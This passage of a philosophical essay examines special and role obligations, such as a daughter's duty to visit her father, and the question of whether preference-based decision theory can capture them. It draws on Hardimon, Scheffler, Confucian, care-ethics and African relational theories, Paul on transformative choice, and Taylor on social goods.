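The pill has more effect if obligations come from a person's sense of who she is. Stern (2013), in *'My station and its duties'*, contrasts three accounts of why a moral requirement binds us. On Christine Korsgaard's account, Ana has an obligation when breaking it would threaten an identity under which she values her life, so a pill that stopped her from identifying as a daughter might free her. A second account, which Stern finds in Hegel, makes duties depend on the authority of a rational community, which Ana can't cancel by changing her mind. On Kant's account, what is right appears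 to us as a command only because we have inclinations to do something else. On a normal Saturday Ana wants to go and hardly notices that she must, so the pill would make the visit feel more like a duty.

### Roles that people would accept on reflection

Michael Hardimon's *Role Obligations* (1994) defends unchosen duties in general. *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (Simmons 2000) quotes Hardimon's definition of a role obligation as "a moral requirement, which attaches to an institutional role". The role's function determines what the requirement is, and the role gives the requirement its force. Sisters, citizens and bus drivers all have such obligations, though only bus drivers chose to take them on.

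Hardimon thinks a role binds the people born into it only if it is reflectively acceptable. This means that someone who stepped back and asked whether people ought to occupy the role would judge it meaningful, rational or good. The test doesn't appeal to Ana's preferences. After taking the pill, she could still judge that it is good for old people to have sons and daughters who look after them, even though she prefers the beach. A woman whose family expects her to serve her brothers for life could, on reflection, reject that role even if she has grown to like it.

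Simmons defends a version of the view that Hardimon attacks, on which roles that society simply imposes on people have no moral force. He can argue that if being a daughter binds Ana only when the role is good, perhaps the reasons that make it good bind her, rather than the role itself.

Moreau's answer in *Morality and Role Obligations* is that roles change people's positions relative to one another. An army officer knows the plan and the terrain, and her soldiers have to obey her. She therefore has a special obligation to protect them, which she didn't have before the army gave her that power. In Moreau's view, she has it even if the war is unjust. If she decides she must stop fighting, she still has to get her soldiers to safety. A family can create dependence in a similar way. If everyone assumes that Ana will look after her father, nobody else makes plans to do so, and he comes to rely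 on her.

Moreau also insists that a duty can be both genuine and very burdensome. Many women feel they owe their parents far more care than anyone asks of their brothers, and they may be right both that they owe it and that the arrangement is unfair. She argues that a role's obligations must be consistent with the equal value of the bearer's life. But she admits she doesn't know exactly where that limit lies, since a rule against all heavy sacrifice would abolish many duties that seem real.

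### Valuing a relationship

In *Relationships and Responsibilities* (1997), Samuel Scheffler argued that part of valuing a relationship for its own sake is seeing it as a source of reasons. If Ana said that she valued her friendship with Ben but saw no more reason to help him than to help anyone else, we would doubt that she valued it. On this account, a sense of obligation is part of caring about someone, rather than a separate burden that morality adds.

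Scheffler's condition is that Ana has *reason* to value the relationship, whether or not she does. A preference theorist therefore can't use it to derive her obligations from what she values, though it may seem to allow that. After the pill she doesn't value her tie to her father, but everything that made it worth valuing is still there. Conversely, if he had been violent to her throughout her childhood, she might have no reason to value the relationship and so no special duty, however guilty she felt.

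Other philosophers see no need to derive the duty from anything. W. D. Ross listed relationships such as child to parent and friend to friend, and wrote that each "is the foundation of a prima facie duty", meaning a duty that other considerations can outweigh. McNaughton and Rawling defend him in *On Defending Deontology* (1998) against the complaint that this explains nothing. They argue that every moral theory has to stop justifying itself somewhere, and that consequentialists don't explain why morality should be concerned only with increasing value. Preference theorists who say that Ana ought to do what she most prefers face a similar question about why she ought to do it.

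### Confucian role ethics

Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont read the Confucian classics as an ethics in which roles come first. In their account, people live their roles rather than play them as an actor might, and they learn how to treat everyone else by first being sons, daughters, brothers and sisters. Ana would not begin as a free individual who needs a reason to take on the role of daughter.

In the *Analects*, a collection of sayings attributed to him, Confucius complains that people call a son filial if he feeds his parents, even though people also feed their dogs and horses. He thinks what matters is respect. If that is right, Ana doesn't fulfil her duty by taking the pill and then visiting her father with indifference. Her attitude to him is part of what she owes him, so she ought to care about him even if she doesn't.

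Critics worry that such an ethics can't condemn a bad role, or a bad demand made in the name of a good one. In a famous passage, a governor boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that where he comes from, fathers cover for their sons and sons for their fathers. Many readers find this humane when the crime is stealing a sheep, but wouldn't if it were murder. Moreau notes that Chinese families have traditionally understood filial piety to require even adult children to obey their parents on all important matters.

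Defenders can point out that the tradition also expects children to object when their parents do wrong. The early Confucian Xunzi went further, saying that one should follow what is right rather than one's father. But this raises the same question that Simmons's view raised for Hardimon, because if a standard of rightness can overrule the role, the role isn't the foundation of ethics. Ames and Rosemont's best answer is that people learn the standard from good examples of sons, fathers and friends, so the standard comes from the roles it corrects. That may be how people learn it, but a slave owner's household also had its admired examples, and we still need to explain what was wrong with them.

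### Who can release Ana?

Suppose Ana has promised to help Ben move house. If she simply fails to turn up, she wrongs Ben as well as making the world slightly worse, and he can complain in a way that a passer-by can't. Philosophers call a duty like Ana's, which is owed to a particular person, a directed duty. R. Jay Wallace argues in *The Moral Nexus* (2019) that moral obligations in general have this structure, so that each corresponds to a claim that somebody else holds.

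Stephen Darwall explains the idea with a man who is standing on your foot. You could point out that your pain is bad and that he is well placed to end it. Anyone who could move him would then have a reason to do so. Or you could tell him to get off, which gives him in particular a reason based on your authority over what happens to your foot. Darwall thinks obligations involve this second kind of reason.

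Ben can release Ana from her promise by telling her not to come. She can't release herself, even if she no longer wants to help, and taking the pill wouldn't release her. Ben's preferences don't settle the matter either. He might have hired movers and secretly hope she stays home, but until he tells her so, she should come. Or he might say, "Don't worry about Saturday," while wishing she would come anyway, and she would then be free to go to the beach. The duty ends because of something Ben does, so we couldn't work out from their complete preference rankings whether it still holds.

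Duties to parents are harder to cancel. Ana's father can excuse her from this Saturday's visit, and perhaps from visiting at all. But even if he told her she owed him nothing, most people would think she shouldn't ignore a call from his hospital.

Moreau uses directedness to argue against the theory that role obligations bind us only because they support valuable institutions. On that theory, Ana would owe her visits mainly to the institution of the family, or to everyone else who does their part in it, and only indirectly to her father. The same objection applies to a utility function that gives "daughters visit their fathers" a high value. The function can represent how important the visit is, but not that Ana lets her father down, in particular, if she doesn't visit.

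### The objection from consent

Many people dislike the idea that Ana could acquire a heavy obligation just by being born. Scheffler (1994), in *Families, Nations, and Strangers*, calls this the voluntarist objection. On this view, people can have special responsibilities to family and friends, but only if they did something to take them on, such as making a promise, joining a group or accepting its benefits.

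The last of these is the most promising for families, because Ana did accept years of care from her father. But a small child can't refuse to be fed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the arrangement is lopsided, since parents usually choose to become parents while children don't choose to be born. A parent's own duties are also a problem for the objection. Scheffler notes that we don't ordinarily think parents have special duties to their children only if they have undertaken to put them first.

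A defender of unchosen duties can also argue that promises depend on one. Ana chose to make her promise to Ben, but she never chose the general duty to keep promises. So even voluntarists must accept some unchosen duties. They can reply, though, that a general duty to keep one's word is much less of a burden than twenty years of caring for someone.

Even if it were true, voluntarism wouldn't help the preference theorist, because it makes obligations depend on what Ana did in the past, not on what she prefers now. If she had agreed at eighteen to look after her father, the voluntarist would agree that she was obligated to, and the pill still wouldn't end that obligation.

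### The objection from outsiders

Special duties also affect people outside the relationship. Scheffler imagines three strangers who have equal claims on one another, until two of them join a group whose members must put each other first. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each have 12 hours a month to help others. As strangers, each gives 6 hours to each of the others and receives 12. Then Ana and Ben become friends, and each gives the other 9 hours and Cal 3. Cal still gives each of them 6. Ana and Ben now receive 15 hours each, and Cal receives 6. They already had the pleasure of a friendship that he lacks, and their duties to each other seem to give them a further advantage at his expense.

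Scheffler calls this the distributive objection, and it is strongest when the insiders are rich. If wealthy families or nations must look after their own first, their duties reinforce inequality. Consent doesn't answer the objection, because Cal is no better off if Ana and Ben agreed to favour each other.

One reply is that friendship couldn't exist if friends couldn't put each other first, and that morality must make room for something so valuable. Scheffler describes two answers. The first is that Cal has interests too, which may limit how much Ana and Ben can promise each other. The second is that the value of friendship to Ana might show that she is *permitted* to favour Ben, but it doesn't explain why she is *required* to.

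The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* sets out Henry Sidgwick's utilitarian reply that everyone gains when people look after those they know. Ana understands what her father needs better than a stranger would, and her affection makes her more likely to provide it. This justifies much ordinary favouritism, but only as an efficient way to do good. If Ana could do slightly more good for a stranger with no long-term side effects, this reply implies that she should leave her father on his own. The reply also doesn't help with the case of Cal, whom nobody is looking after.

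The objection seems to limit special duties rather than refute them. Ana can owe her father more than she owes Cal and still owe Cal something, and the more desperate Cal's situation is, the weaker her excuse for ignoring him. According to *The Justification of Associative Duties*, some philosophers go further and accept special duties only if they never override the demands of equality. Scheffler doesn't say whether the duties are genuine. He thinks the objections come from freedom and equality, values most of us hold as firmly as our loyalties, so the conflict is within ordinary morality.

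### Ranking neglect low

A preference theorist can include an unchosen duty in several ways. The simplest, used by consequentializers, is to give neglect a low utility. Suppose Ana assigns 2 to the enjoyment of visiting her father and 5 to going to the beach, but subtracts 6 for neglecting him. The beach then scores −1, so she visits him.

This also gives the right advice about the pill until she takes it. On Friday night she ranks "take the pill and go to the beach" at −1 too, because it involves neglecting him, so she refuses it. But if someone slips the pill into her coffee, then by Saturday the penalty is gone, the beach scores 5, and nothing in her ranking favours the visit. The theorist could still judge Saturday by Friday's ranking, since on Friday Ana wanted her father to have company whether or not she still cared. That works for Ana, but a sister who never cared about him has no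 earlier ranking to appeal to, even though she is just as much his daughter.

Ranking neglect low therefore lets preferences represent a dutiful person, and the penalty can guide her once she has decided how large it should be. But the penalty doesn't explain the duty, because the duty can exist without it. The penalty also causes trouble when preferences are added up across people. If the visit is worth 2 to Ana's father and his scale is comparable with hers, their total is 4 when she visits. With the pill in her coffee, she goes to the beach and the total is 5, so a planner who added up these numbers would have a reason to drug her.

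### Treating duties as limits

Another approach extends to duties what Lehtinen suggested for commitments, leaving Ana's utilities alone and removing the options that her duties forbid. She chooses the best of what remains:

$$\max_{x \,\in\, X \cap D} u(x),$$

where $X$ contains everything she could do and $D$ everything her duties allow. If $D$ excludes the beach, she visits her father, and she should still do so after the pill, because the pill changes $u$ but not $D$. This also resembles how people deliberate. When Ana says that she can't come to the beach because she has to see her father, she isn't reporting that the beach scored badly.

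The model passes the test because $D$ doesn't come from Ana's preferences. The model represents what a dutiful person would choose and gives her usable guidance, but the explanation of her duty lies entirely outside the utility function. It works better than the penalty for aggregation because $u$ can measure how well Ana's own life goes without making neglect look like a harm to her.

As with Ben's letters, emergencies are the difficulty. If Ben collapses on Saturday morning, $D$ has to allow Ana to drive him to hospital, and someone must first weigh her father's claim against Ben's. Once $D$ allows the drive, her father's claim has no further effect in the model. But Moreau argues that an outweighed obligation often gives rise to others. Ana should at least ring her father to explain, and perhaps visit him on Sunday.

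### What Ana would want if she knew everything

The theorist can also appeal to the preferences Ana would have if she were fully informed and thinking clearly, instead of her actual ones. Many mistakes about duty come from ignorance. If Ana prefers the beach because she thinks her father enjoys his Saturdays alone, she might change her mind if she learned that he doesn't.

But the pill didn't affect her beliefs. She already knows that he is lonely, and could learn every detail of his day without being moved by it. Some philosophers, including Michael Smith, would answer that a fully *rational* person would also want what she has reason to do, and that all such people would agree. If so, the ideal Ana wants to visit her father, and the theory correctly implies that even a sister who never cared should visit him. But we still need to know why that preference is the rational one. If it is rational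 because her father has a claim on her, then the duty comes first, as Carritt and Ross objected. If coherence is all that rationality requires, a daughter who is cold but consistent has no obligation to visit.

Smith's version can represent the duty. It would also explain the duty if he could show, without assuming the duty, that every rational person would come to care, but philosophers dispute whether anyone can show this. Ana can't learn what she owes her father from her ideal ranking any more than from her actual one. Using her ideal preferences in an aggregate would also replace the preferences she has with ones she may never have, so the total may not measure how satisfied anyone is.

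### How people judge duties to family

Psychologists have studied how far ordinary moral judgements depend on relationships. Calcott and Earp, in *Relational Moral Philosophy Needs Relational Moral Psychology*, describe Margaret Clark and Judson Mills's distinction between communal relationships, in which people respond to each other's needs, and exchange relationships, in which they expect a comparable benefit in return. In experiments from 1979, people who had done someone a favour liked that person more for repaying it if they wanted an exchange relationship, but less if they wanted a communal one. Communal care can also be one-sided. We would blame a parent for forgetting to pack a small child's sandwich, but we wouldn't blame the child for not packing the parent's.

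Brian Earp, Killian McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested whether such expectations predict moral judgements. They asked 423 Americans how far people in various relationships, such as siblings, housemates and romantic partners, should provide care, follow a hierarchy, reciprocate benefits or have a sexual relationship. Another 1,320 people then rated how wrong various actions would be in particular relationships. The first group's expectations predicted the second group's ratings very precisely, and better than models based on genetic relatedness, social closeness or how much the two people depended on each other. So people don't seem to judge obligations by closeness alone, with Ana owing more to whoever is closer to her.

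Ryan McManus, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Liane Young (2020) looked at obligations to kin in five studies. Participants thought better of a person in a story for helping a stranger than for helping a relative, but if she had to choose between them, they thought worse of her for choosing the stranger. They also judged her more harshly for neglecting a relative than for neglecting a stranger. The researchers traced these patterns to whether participants thought she had met or violated an obligation. In the last study, the person held a role that required impartiality, and participants preferred her to help the stranger. By these standards, Ana would earn more praise for visiting Cal than for visiting her father on a day when only one of them needed her, but less if visiting Cal meant leaving her father alone.

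The results support the claim that ordinary morality includes special duties, which matters because Scheffler and other defenders of these duties appeal to ordinary morality. But the results can't establish that the duties are genuine. Earp and his colleagues predict what people condemn from what they expect, and both the expectations and the condemnation could be mistaken in the same way. If respondents thought it worse for a daughter to neglect her father than for a son to do so, a model could predict their answers perfectly, and Ana could still ask why her brother should be judged less harshly.

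## What if relationships make the person who has the preferences?

Ana learned what a daughter owes her father mostly from her family, which also gave her many of her tastes and most of her words for right and wrong. Decision theory starts with her preferences. Communitarian critics think this is too late to start, because her relationships have already made her the person who has those preferences.

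This objection combines four claims, and someone can accept one and reject the others. The *causal claim* is that relationships shape what people want. Ana may like company because she grew up in a noisy house. The *conceptual claim* is that relationships supply the ideas people use to value things, so Ana couldn't want to be a loyal friend if nobody had ever shown her what loyalty is. The *constitutive claim* is that relationships partly make a person who she is, rather than just influencing her. On this view, Ana's tie to her father is part of her identity, while her liking for coffee is just something she has. The *standing claim* is that people matter morally because of how they relate, or could relate, to others.

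Hardly anyone denies the causal claim. The others are more controversial, and their defenders come from traditions that had quite different problems in mind.

### Sandel and Taylor on the self

Michael Sandel defended the constitutive claim in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), a critique of John Rawls. Rawls had asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their place in society or what they valued. Sandel thought this treated the self as separate from all its attachments and able to drop any of them. But when Ana thinks hard about her life, she discovers how much of it already involves her father. She doesn't choose "daughter" from the available roles. In Sandel's view, someone with no such ties would lack character and moral depth, and wouldn't be especially free.

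Rawls answered in 1985 that his thought experiment implies nothing about what selves are. People can reason as if they didn't know their own values, much as an actor can play Macbeth without believing he is a king. A decision theorist can say something similar, because a utility function describes how Ana ranks her options without implying anything about what kind of thing she is.

The constitutive claim is also hard to accept literally. If Ana couldn't exist without her friendship with Ben, she couldn't survive losing it. But people do outlive their friendships, and grieve for the friends they lose. On a better reading, relationships give Ana an identity under which she values her life, as in Korsgaard's account of obligation. Losing Ben could then change what she cares about without replacing her with somebody else.

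Charles Taylor's best-known argument supports the conceptual claim. In *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), he distinguished two ways of evaluating desires. When Ana chooses between a swim and an early lunch, she only has to work out which she wants more. But if she is tempted to read Ben's letters, she may think the desire itself is shabby, and think less of herself for having it. Taylor called the second way strong evaluation. It depends on words like "shabby" and "loyal", which people learn by talking with one another.

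In *Atomism* (1979), Taylor argued that people who value the freedom to choose must also value the capacity for it, and since this capacity develops only in certain kinds of society, they have an obligation to help sustain such a society. Even if he is right, the obligation is to a general way of life, and it doesn't settle what Ana owes her father in particular.

### Care ethics and relational autonomy

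Care ethicists start from the fact that everyone begins life helpless. Annette Baier called people "second persons" because they learn to be persons from those they once depended on. Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, uses dependence to defend the standing claim. She says that her daughter, like each of us, is "some mother's child", and that this gives her daughter a claim to equal treatment that doesn't rest on an ability to reason. A critic can ask about a child whom nobody loves. Kittay can answer that anyone who survived infancy received care from someone, but it would be odd if a neglected child had a weaker claim on us because he had received less care.

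Other feminists have asked what it takes to govern one's own life. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several answers in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). On modest accounts, people need others in order to develop the skills of self-government, such as imagining alternatives and trusting their own judgement. Marina Oshana goes further, arguing that autonomy depends partly on a person's current social circumstances. In her view, a wife who must obey her husband isn't autonomous, even if she chose the arrangement and still endorses it. John Christman objects that this denies autonomy to people who have thought carefully and chosen a life of obedience. He would look instead at how a person came to hold her values, and whether she would reject them if she reflected on that history.

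### A person through other persons

*Ubuntu* thinkers often quote the maxim *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons". The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti built a theory of personhood on similar ideas. In a passage quoted in *African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals*, he wrote in 1984 that in African thought "it is the community which defines the person as person", not a fixed quality such as rationality or memory. He thought people acquire personhood gradually, by taking on a place in the community and its obligations, so a newborn doesn't have it yet and an adult can fail to achieve it.

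Menkiti's "person" is therefore closer to "admirable human being" than to "separate individual". If Ana looks after her father, she becomes more of a person, and if she abandons him, she becomes less of one, but she exists either way. Bernard Matolino reads Menkiti as making a metaphysical claim about what persons are, while Ikuenobe (2017), in *Matolino’s misunderstanding of Menkiti’s African moral view of the person and community*, defends him as a theorist of moral personhood. On the moral reading, his view doesn't conflict with decision theory, because it is about what Ana should aim at rather than what she is made of.

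The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye thought Menkiti gave the community too large a role. He held that people are social by nature but can also reason and choose, which lets them criticize the community that raised them. He concluded from this that we have strong duties to support one another, but that individual rights limit those duties.

### Does Metz's theory need the constitutive claim?

Metz rejects that inference. His *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022) draws on African thought to construct a principle of right action that philosophers anywhere could accept, and its first part is titled "African Ethics without a Metaphysical Ground". He holds that "nothing moral can follow from anything merely metaphysical" (quoted in Andanda and Düwell 2024, *Individualistic Versus Relational Ethics*). Suppose Ana's family trained her from childhood to serve her brothers, and that this made her who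 she is. It doesn't follow that she should go on serving them, because a cruel upbringing forms a person as thoroughly as a kind one.

Metz relies on the standing claim instead. For him, beings have full moral status if they can by nature take part in communal relationships as both subjects and objects. Subjects identify with others and care for them, and objects can be identified with and cared for by others. Most animals can only be objects, so they have partial status, while a shrub has none. A man too drunk to care about anyone keeps his full status because he still has the capacity. For Metz, our basic duty is to honour this capacity rather than promote it. We must not stunt it in others, and we have positive duties to form communal relationships and help others do so. Ana can identify with others in Metz's sense, as part of a "we", without believing that the group is part of what she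 is.

In *How not to ground an African moral theory*, Flikschuh (2025) objects that Metz does metaphysics himself when he derives people's moral status from their properties. She asks whether he is rejecting metaphysical foundations in general or only African ones. Metz could reply that he starts from a moral premise, that the capacity for communal relationships is supremely valuable, which he defends by appeal to moral judgements. But Gyekye's defenders could add a moral premise too, perhaps that people ought to live in a way that suits their social nature.

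Andanda and Düwell doubt that it is useful to contrast relational African ethics with individualist Western ethics. They argue that Kant based ethics on capacities all human beings share, and that people form a community by recognizing one another's rights. They also point out that African views differ widely, and that some scholars find individualism in them. They think ethics has to begin with our common human nature, including the questions "who am I?" and "where does my human self come from?", which they say Metz overlooks.

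Metz (2025) replies in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory* that his geographical labels mark what is prominent in a tradition, not what is essential or unique to it. He also argues that common ground often settles too little. The Golden Rule, which appears in all the long-standing traditions, doesn't tell us what to do when a burden has to fall on somebody. Many traditions value human dignity, but whether they should permit euthanasia depends on whether dignity comes from being alive, from autonomy or from the capacity to love and be loved. And if ethics must start from a shared human nature, Andanda and Düwell have ruled out in advance the view that we should change that nature.

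Metz makes a good case for studying differences between theories, but he doesn't entirely avoid questions about human nature, because his own theory depends on which relationships a being is capable of by nature. His disagreement with Andanda and Düwell is partly about whether such facts can justify a moral principle or only show whom it protects.

### The relationship or the person in it?

In an earlier version of his theory, Metz located moral value in relationships themselves. Molefe (2017), in *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, objected that this focuses on the wrong thing. If a father sees his daughter drowning, he should think about her and the danger she is in, not about what her death would do to their relationship. Oyowe similarly worried that promoting friendly relationships might sometimes justify sacrificing an individual's freedom. Metz's later theory is less open to both objections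 because it bases duties on the individuals who are capable of relationships, and requires us to honour that capacity in each of them.

This change creates a new difficulty. Woodard, in *Metz on the Common Good and the Relational Theory*, asks why the capacity for communal relationships should be supremely valuable if the relationships are not. We usually value a capacity for what it makes possible. Woodard grants that the capacity helps Metz explain why people must not sacrifice one person for more friendship elsewhere. But its usefulness to the theory is not evidence that the capacity has this value.

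Woodard also imagines someone who uses her capacity for relationships in a toxic one that makes everyone in it miserable. If the capacity gives us reasons to use it, we need to explain why it doesn't give her a reason to use it this way. Metz can partly answer this, because solidarity as he defines it includes acting to improve the other person's condition, and a relationship that only makes people miserable would fall short of that. But this explains what is wrong with the relationship by its effects on the people in it, and Woodard suspects that such explanations lead back to valuing relationships for the good they do.

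Woodard's remaining doubt is about moral status. He imagines two beings, Agent and Patient, whom we could benefit equally, though we can help only one. Agent has a natural capacity to act, but something prevents her from ever using it. Patient lacks the capacity altogether. Metz's theory favours Agent, and Woodard can't see why she should matter more. Metz defends degrees of moral status by appeal to cases, such as the judgement that we should save a chimpanzee before a cat. Such cases may show that some beings matter more than others, but not that an unused capacity to act is the reason. Metz also holds that people who can no longer identify with others, for instance because of dementia, have only partial moral status, though still higher than that of animals. If Ana's father developed dementia, few people would accept that he now mattered less.

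Woodard keeps Metz's account of communal relationships but values these relationships for what they contribute to people's lives. Metz had objected that welfare-based theories misdescribe ordinary courtesy, since the reason to greet an elder involves respect, not just everyone's welfare. Woodard replies that Ana should greet her elderly neighbour in order to take part in a practice of respecting people. Welfare is relevant only to whether the practice is worth having. If we found that it generally made people's lives worse, we would have reason to reform it or give it up. If an account like this works, we could take relational duties seriously and still explain their value in terms of the good of individuals.

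### What each claim would change in decision theory

The causal claim doesn't prevent us from representing the preferences Ana has this Saturday, because the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions concern how her preferences relate to one another, not how she acquired them. But the claim does matter when we use preferences to judge the institutions that shape them. If a town closes its youth clubs and the next generation grows up preferring to stay at home, the fact that nobody misses the clubs is weak evidence that closing them did no harm.

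The conceptual claim implies a limit on which options a person can rank. A child who doesn't yet understand promises can't prefer keeping one to breaking one. Decision theory begins with options that somebody has already described, so it is compatible with this limit, but it can't explain how people come to see new possibilities. The standing claim concerns whose interests a social total should include and how heavily to count them, which doesn't affect anyone's own ranking.

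Even if the constitutive claim is true, Ana can rank her options at any one moment, as the person her relationships have made her. The problem arises when a choice will change the relationships that make her who she is, because she may later disagree with her earlier self about which option is better.

### Choosing to become someone else

L. A. Paul made such choices a central topic in decision theory with *Transformative Experience* (2014). She describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and that change what they care about. Having a first child often does both. Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a man who hesitated to have children because he didn't want to become as boring as his friends who were parents. He eventually had a child and became just as boring, but he was happy.

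Suppose Ana has no children and is deciding whether to have one. She rates each life by how good it looks given what she values at the time. Now she gives childlessness 6 and parenthood 4. If she became a parent, she would give them 3 and 9, partly because childlessness would then mean a life without the child she has. These ratings are not all-things-considered rankings. If her current ratings were, they would already take her future attitudes into account and would settle her decision.

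One proposal is to average the two points of view. Richard Pettigrew defends a theory of this kind in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), where he treats a person's past, present and future selves rather like the members of a group who must decide together. If Ana's present self has weight $w$ and her later self has the rest, the averages are

$$\text{childlessness: } 6w + 3(1-w) = 3 + 3w, \qquad \text{parenthood: } 4w + 9(1-w) = 9 - 5w.$$

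Parenthood scores higher if $9 - 5w > 3 + 3w$, which means $w < 0.75$. With equal weights, the scores are 6.5 to 4.5 in its favor.

Ana's preferences don't determine how much weight to give her present self and her later self. She might favour her present self, who has to decide, or her later self, who will live with the decision for forty years. But if the number of years were reason enough to favour her later self, it could also justify giving her a drug that made her love a life she now considers worthless.

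The averages also assume that 1 point means the same to both selves. But the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, so 1 and 3 would describe the later Ana's preferences as well as 3 and 9 do. With the new numbers, parenthood would win only if $w$ were below 0.5. At $w = 0.6$, parenthood wins by 6 to 4.8 on the original numbers, but childlessness wins by 4 to 3.6 on the new ones. We could try to match the scales by finding something that matters equally to Ana before and after, perhaps relief from a migraine, but parenthood might change how much that matters to her too.

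It isn't even clear which later self's preferences should count. If Ana never has a child, the later self who rates childlessness far below parenthood will never exist. A childless Ana would presumably go on rating childlessness at 6. If we count only the selves who would exist under each option, childlessness scores 6 whatever the weight, so parenthood wins only if $9 - 5w > 6$, or $w < 0.6$. Ana will probably be glad of whichever choice she makes, so she can't use her later satisfaction to judge which choice was right.

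Paul is more concerned that Ana can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for her. A decision theorist can treat this as ordinary uncertainty. If other parents' experiences suggest an 80 per cent chance that she will rate parenthood at 9 and a 20 per cent chance that she will rate it at 2, her expected later rating is 7.6. Paul objects that Ana would then be basing one of the most personal choices of her life on statistics about strangers. Paul suggests asking instead whether Ana wants to discover what she would become. Ana can have that preference now, and a utility function can represent it. But the preference doesn't determine how much she should sacrifice for the discovery, or what she owes to the person she already is.

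### Preferences that fit an oppressive relationship

Some people come to want only what their relationships allow them. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences, and Jon Elster compared them with those of the fox in the fable, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen cited a 1944 health survey, taken the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers but only 2.5 per cent of the widows described their health as poor or indifferent, although widows were especially deprived. Martha Nussbaum described Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage and seems to have thought of the abuse as painful but part of a woman's lot.

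Averaging wouldn't help if Ana's family had raised her to serve her brothers. She might have preferred to serve them at six, at thirty and at seventy, and then every weighting of her selves would recommend it. Pointing out that her family caused the preference isn't enough either, since her upbringing also explains why she loves her father. Serene Khader proposes that we look for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing and that she would probably give up under better conditions. This test separates the two cases, but it relies on a view about what makes a life go well, which Ana's preferences don't provide. Khader also warns outsiders against assuming that a woman accepts her situation, since the woman may be making the best bargain available to her.

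How someone acquired a preference can matter even when the preference is a good one. Luís Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Cornelius Ewuoso suggest that Metz should welcome biotechnology that makes people more sympathetic and cooperative. Metz replies that he wouldn't want a wife who was with him because of drugs, and that he would feel much the same about genetic enhancement. He wants her to have been able to choose otherwise, and to have chosen as herself. Many people would agree. But an ordinary childhood also gives people affections they didn't choose, so Metz still needs to say what makes an affection someone's own.

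### Questioning the ties that formed us

Liberals often answer that a preference is Ana's own if she can question it. Will Kymlicka argued in 1989 that liberalism needs only the claim that people can reconsider any particular attachment, not the claim that a self exists before it has any attachments. Ana can't set aside all her relationships at once, but she can rely on some of them while she examines another. Sandel conceded that people help to redraw the boundaries of their identity, and Kymlicka thought this left little difference between their views.

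Sen similarly argues that a person who discovers that she belongs to a certain family or people still has to decide how much this should matter to her. Pauer-Studer (2006), in *Identity, Commitment, and Morality*, contrasts this with the views of Korsgaard and Elizabeth Anderson, who build a moral principle into the identity of any rational agent. Sen needs only a self that can examine its reasons. Pauer-Studer's example is an aspiring writer who gives up after years of failure and decides to become a musician, but is still the person who made that change.

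Feminists had a particular reason to insist on this ability. Marilyn Friedman pointed out in 1989 that communitarians' favourite examples, such as families, neighbourhoods and nations, have often kept women subordinate. Humanists International's *On a Communitarian Ethos, Equality and Human Rights in Africa* (2006) makes a similar criticism of African communitarianism, arguing that even its moderate versions are authoritarian and sexist. Metz accepts that some African philosophers have approved of giving men and women different opportunities, and he leaves that part of the tradition out of his theory. When Qingjuan Sun objected that his ethic threatens the right to be alone, Metz answered that a duty to share our lives with others wouldn't entitle anyone to force us to do so. He added that we may also have a duty to be friendly to ourselves, which could sometimes mean withdrawing from others.

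Friedman's solution was that friendships and other communities people choose could help them judge the ones they were born into. Ben might be the first to ask Ana why her brother never gives up a Saturday. She could then decide to visit less often, or decide that her father needs her and keep visiting as before. If she keeps visiting, her ranking of Saturdays stays the same, but she now has a reason for it that she has examined.

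The freedom to leave also has to be real. If a woman can leave her husband only by losing her home, her children and everyone she knows, we can infer little from her staying about whether she values the marriage. She needs money of her own and somewhere to go, and she is more likely to have them if she has friends outside the family.

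## Can a shared good be divided into benefits to each person?

Some critics of decision theory accept that two friends, Ana and Ben, are separate people with separate preferences, but deny that the value of their friendship can be divided into a benefit to her and a benefit to him. For example, when Ben asks Ana why her brother never gives up a Saturday, they may talk until midnight, and neither could have had that conversation alone. If these critics are right, a total of individual utilities would leave something out even if it described each person perfectly.

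Charles Taylor made the best-known case for this view in his essay "Irreducibly Social Goods" (1990). As Vuille (2013) reads him in *La notion taylorienne de bien irréductiblement social*, a good is irreducibly social if several people share it and we can't describe it as a collection of goods for individuals.

### Taylor on culture and friendship

Taylor grants that many shared goods do divide in this way. A dam protects everyone who lives beside a river, but only because one dam is cheaper than many separate defences. With better technology, a rich landowner could protect only his own property with a force field while his neighbours were flooded. Levy points out in *All Good Things* that clean air is also a good for each person separately, since we each breathe our own share of it.

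Taylor thinks culture is different. When Ana waves to Ben across the street, her movement is a greeting because people where they live treat it as one. According to Taylor, many of the things we value depend on shared meanings in the same way. Ana and Ben value being frank with each other as equals, which people in medieval Japan might have found incomprehensible or offensive. People can prevent a flood without building a dam, but they can't have this kind of friendship without a culture in which it makes sense. Taylor concludes that anyone who thinks such friendships are good must also think that the culture is good in itself, not just as a tool. Since a culture belongs to a whole society, he takes its goodness to be irreducibly social.

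Vuille objects that people can enjoy coffee without valuing matter for its own sake, even though coffee couldn't exist without matter. He adds that a culture's benefits don't automatically reach everyone, since a despot can keep most of them for his own family. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, argues that culture itself depends on other things. Some cultures see death as a release and others as a defeat, but none could interpret it if nobody died. If we must value whatever makes our choices possible, we must also value brute facts like death, and Keba finds it arbitrary to stop at culture. So it doesn't follow that whatever is indispensable to a good is good in itself. Ana still has a reason to protect the culture that makes her friendships possible, but it could be the same kind of reason she has to protect the dam.

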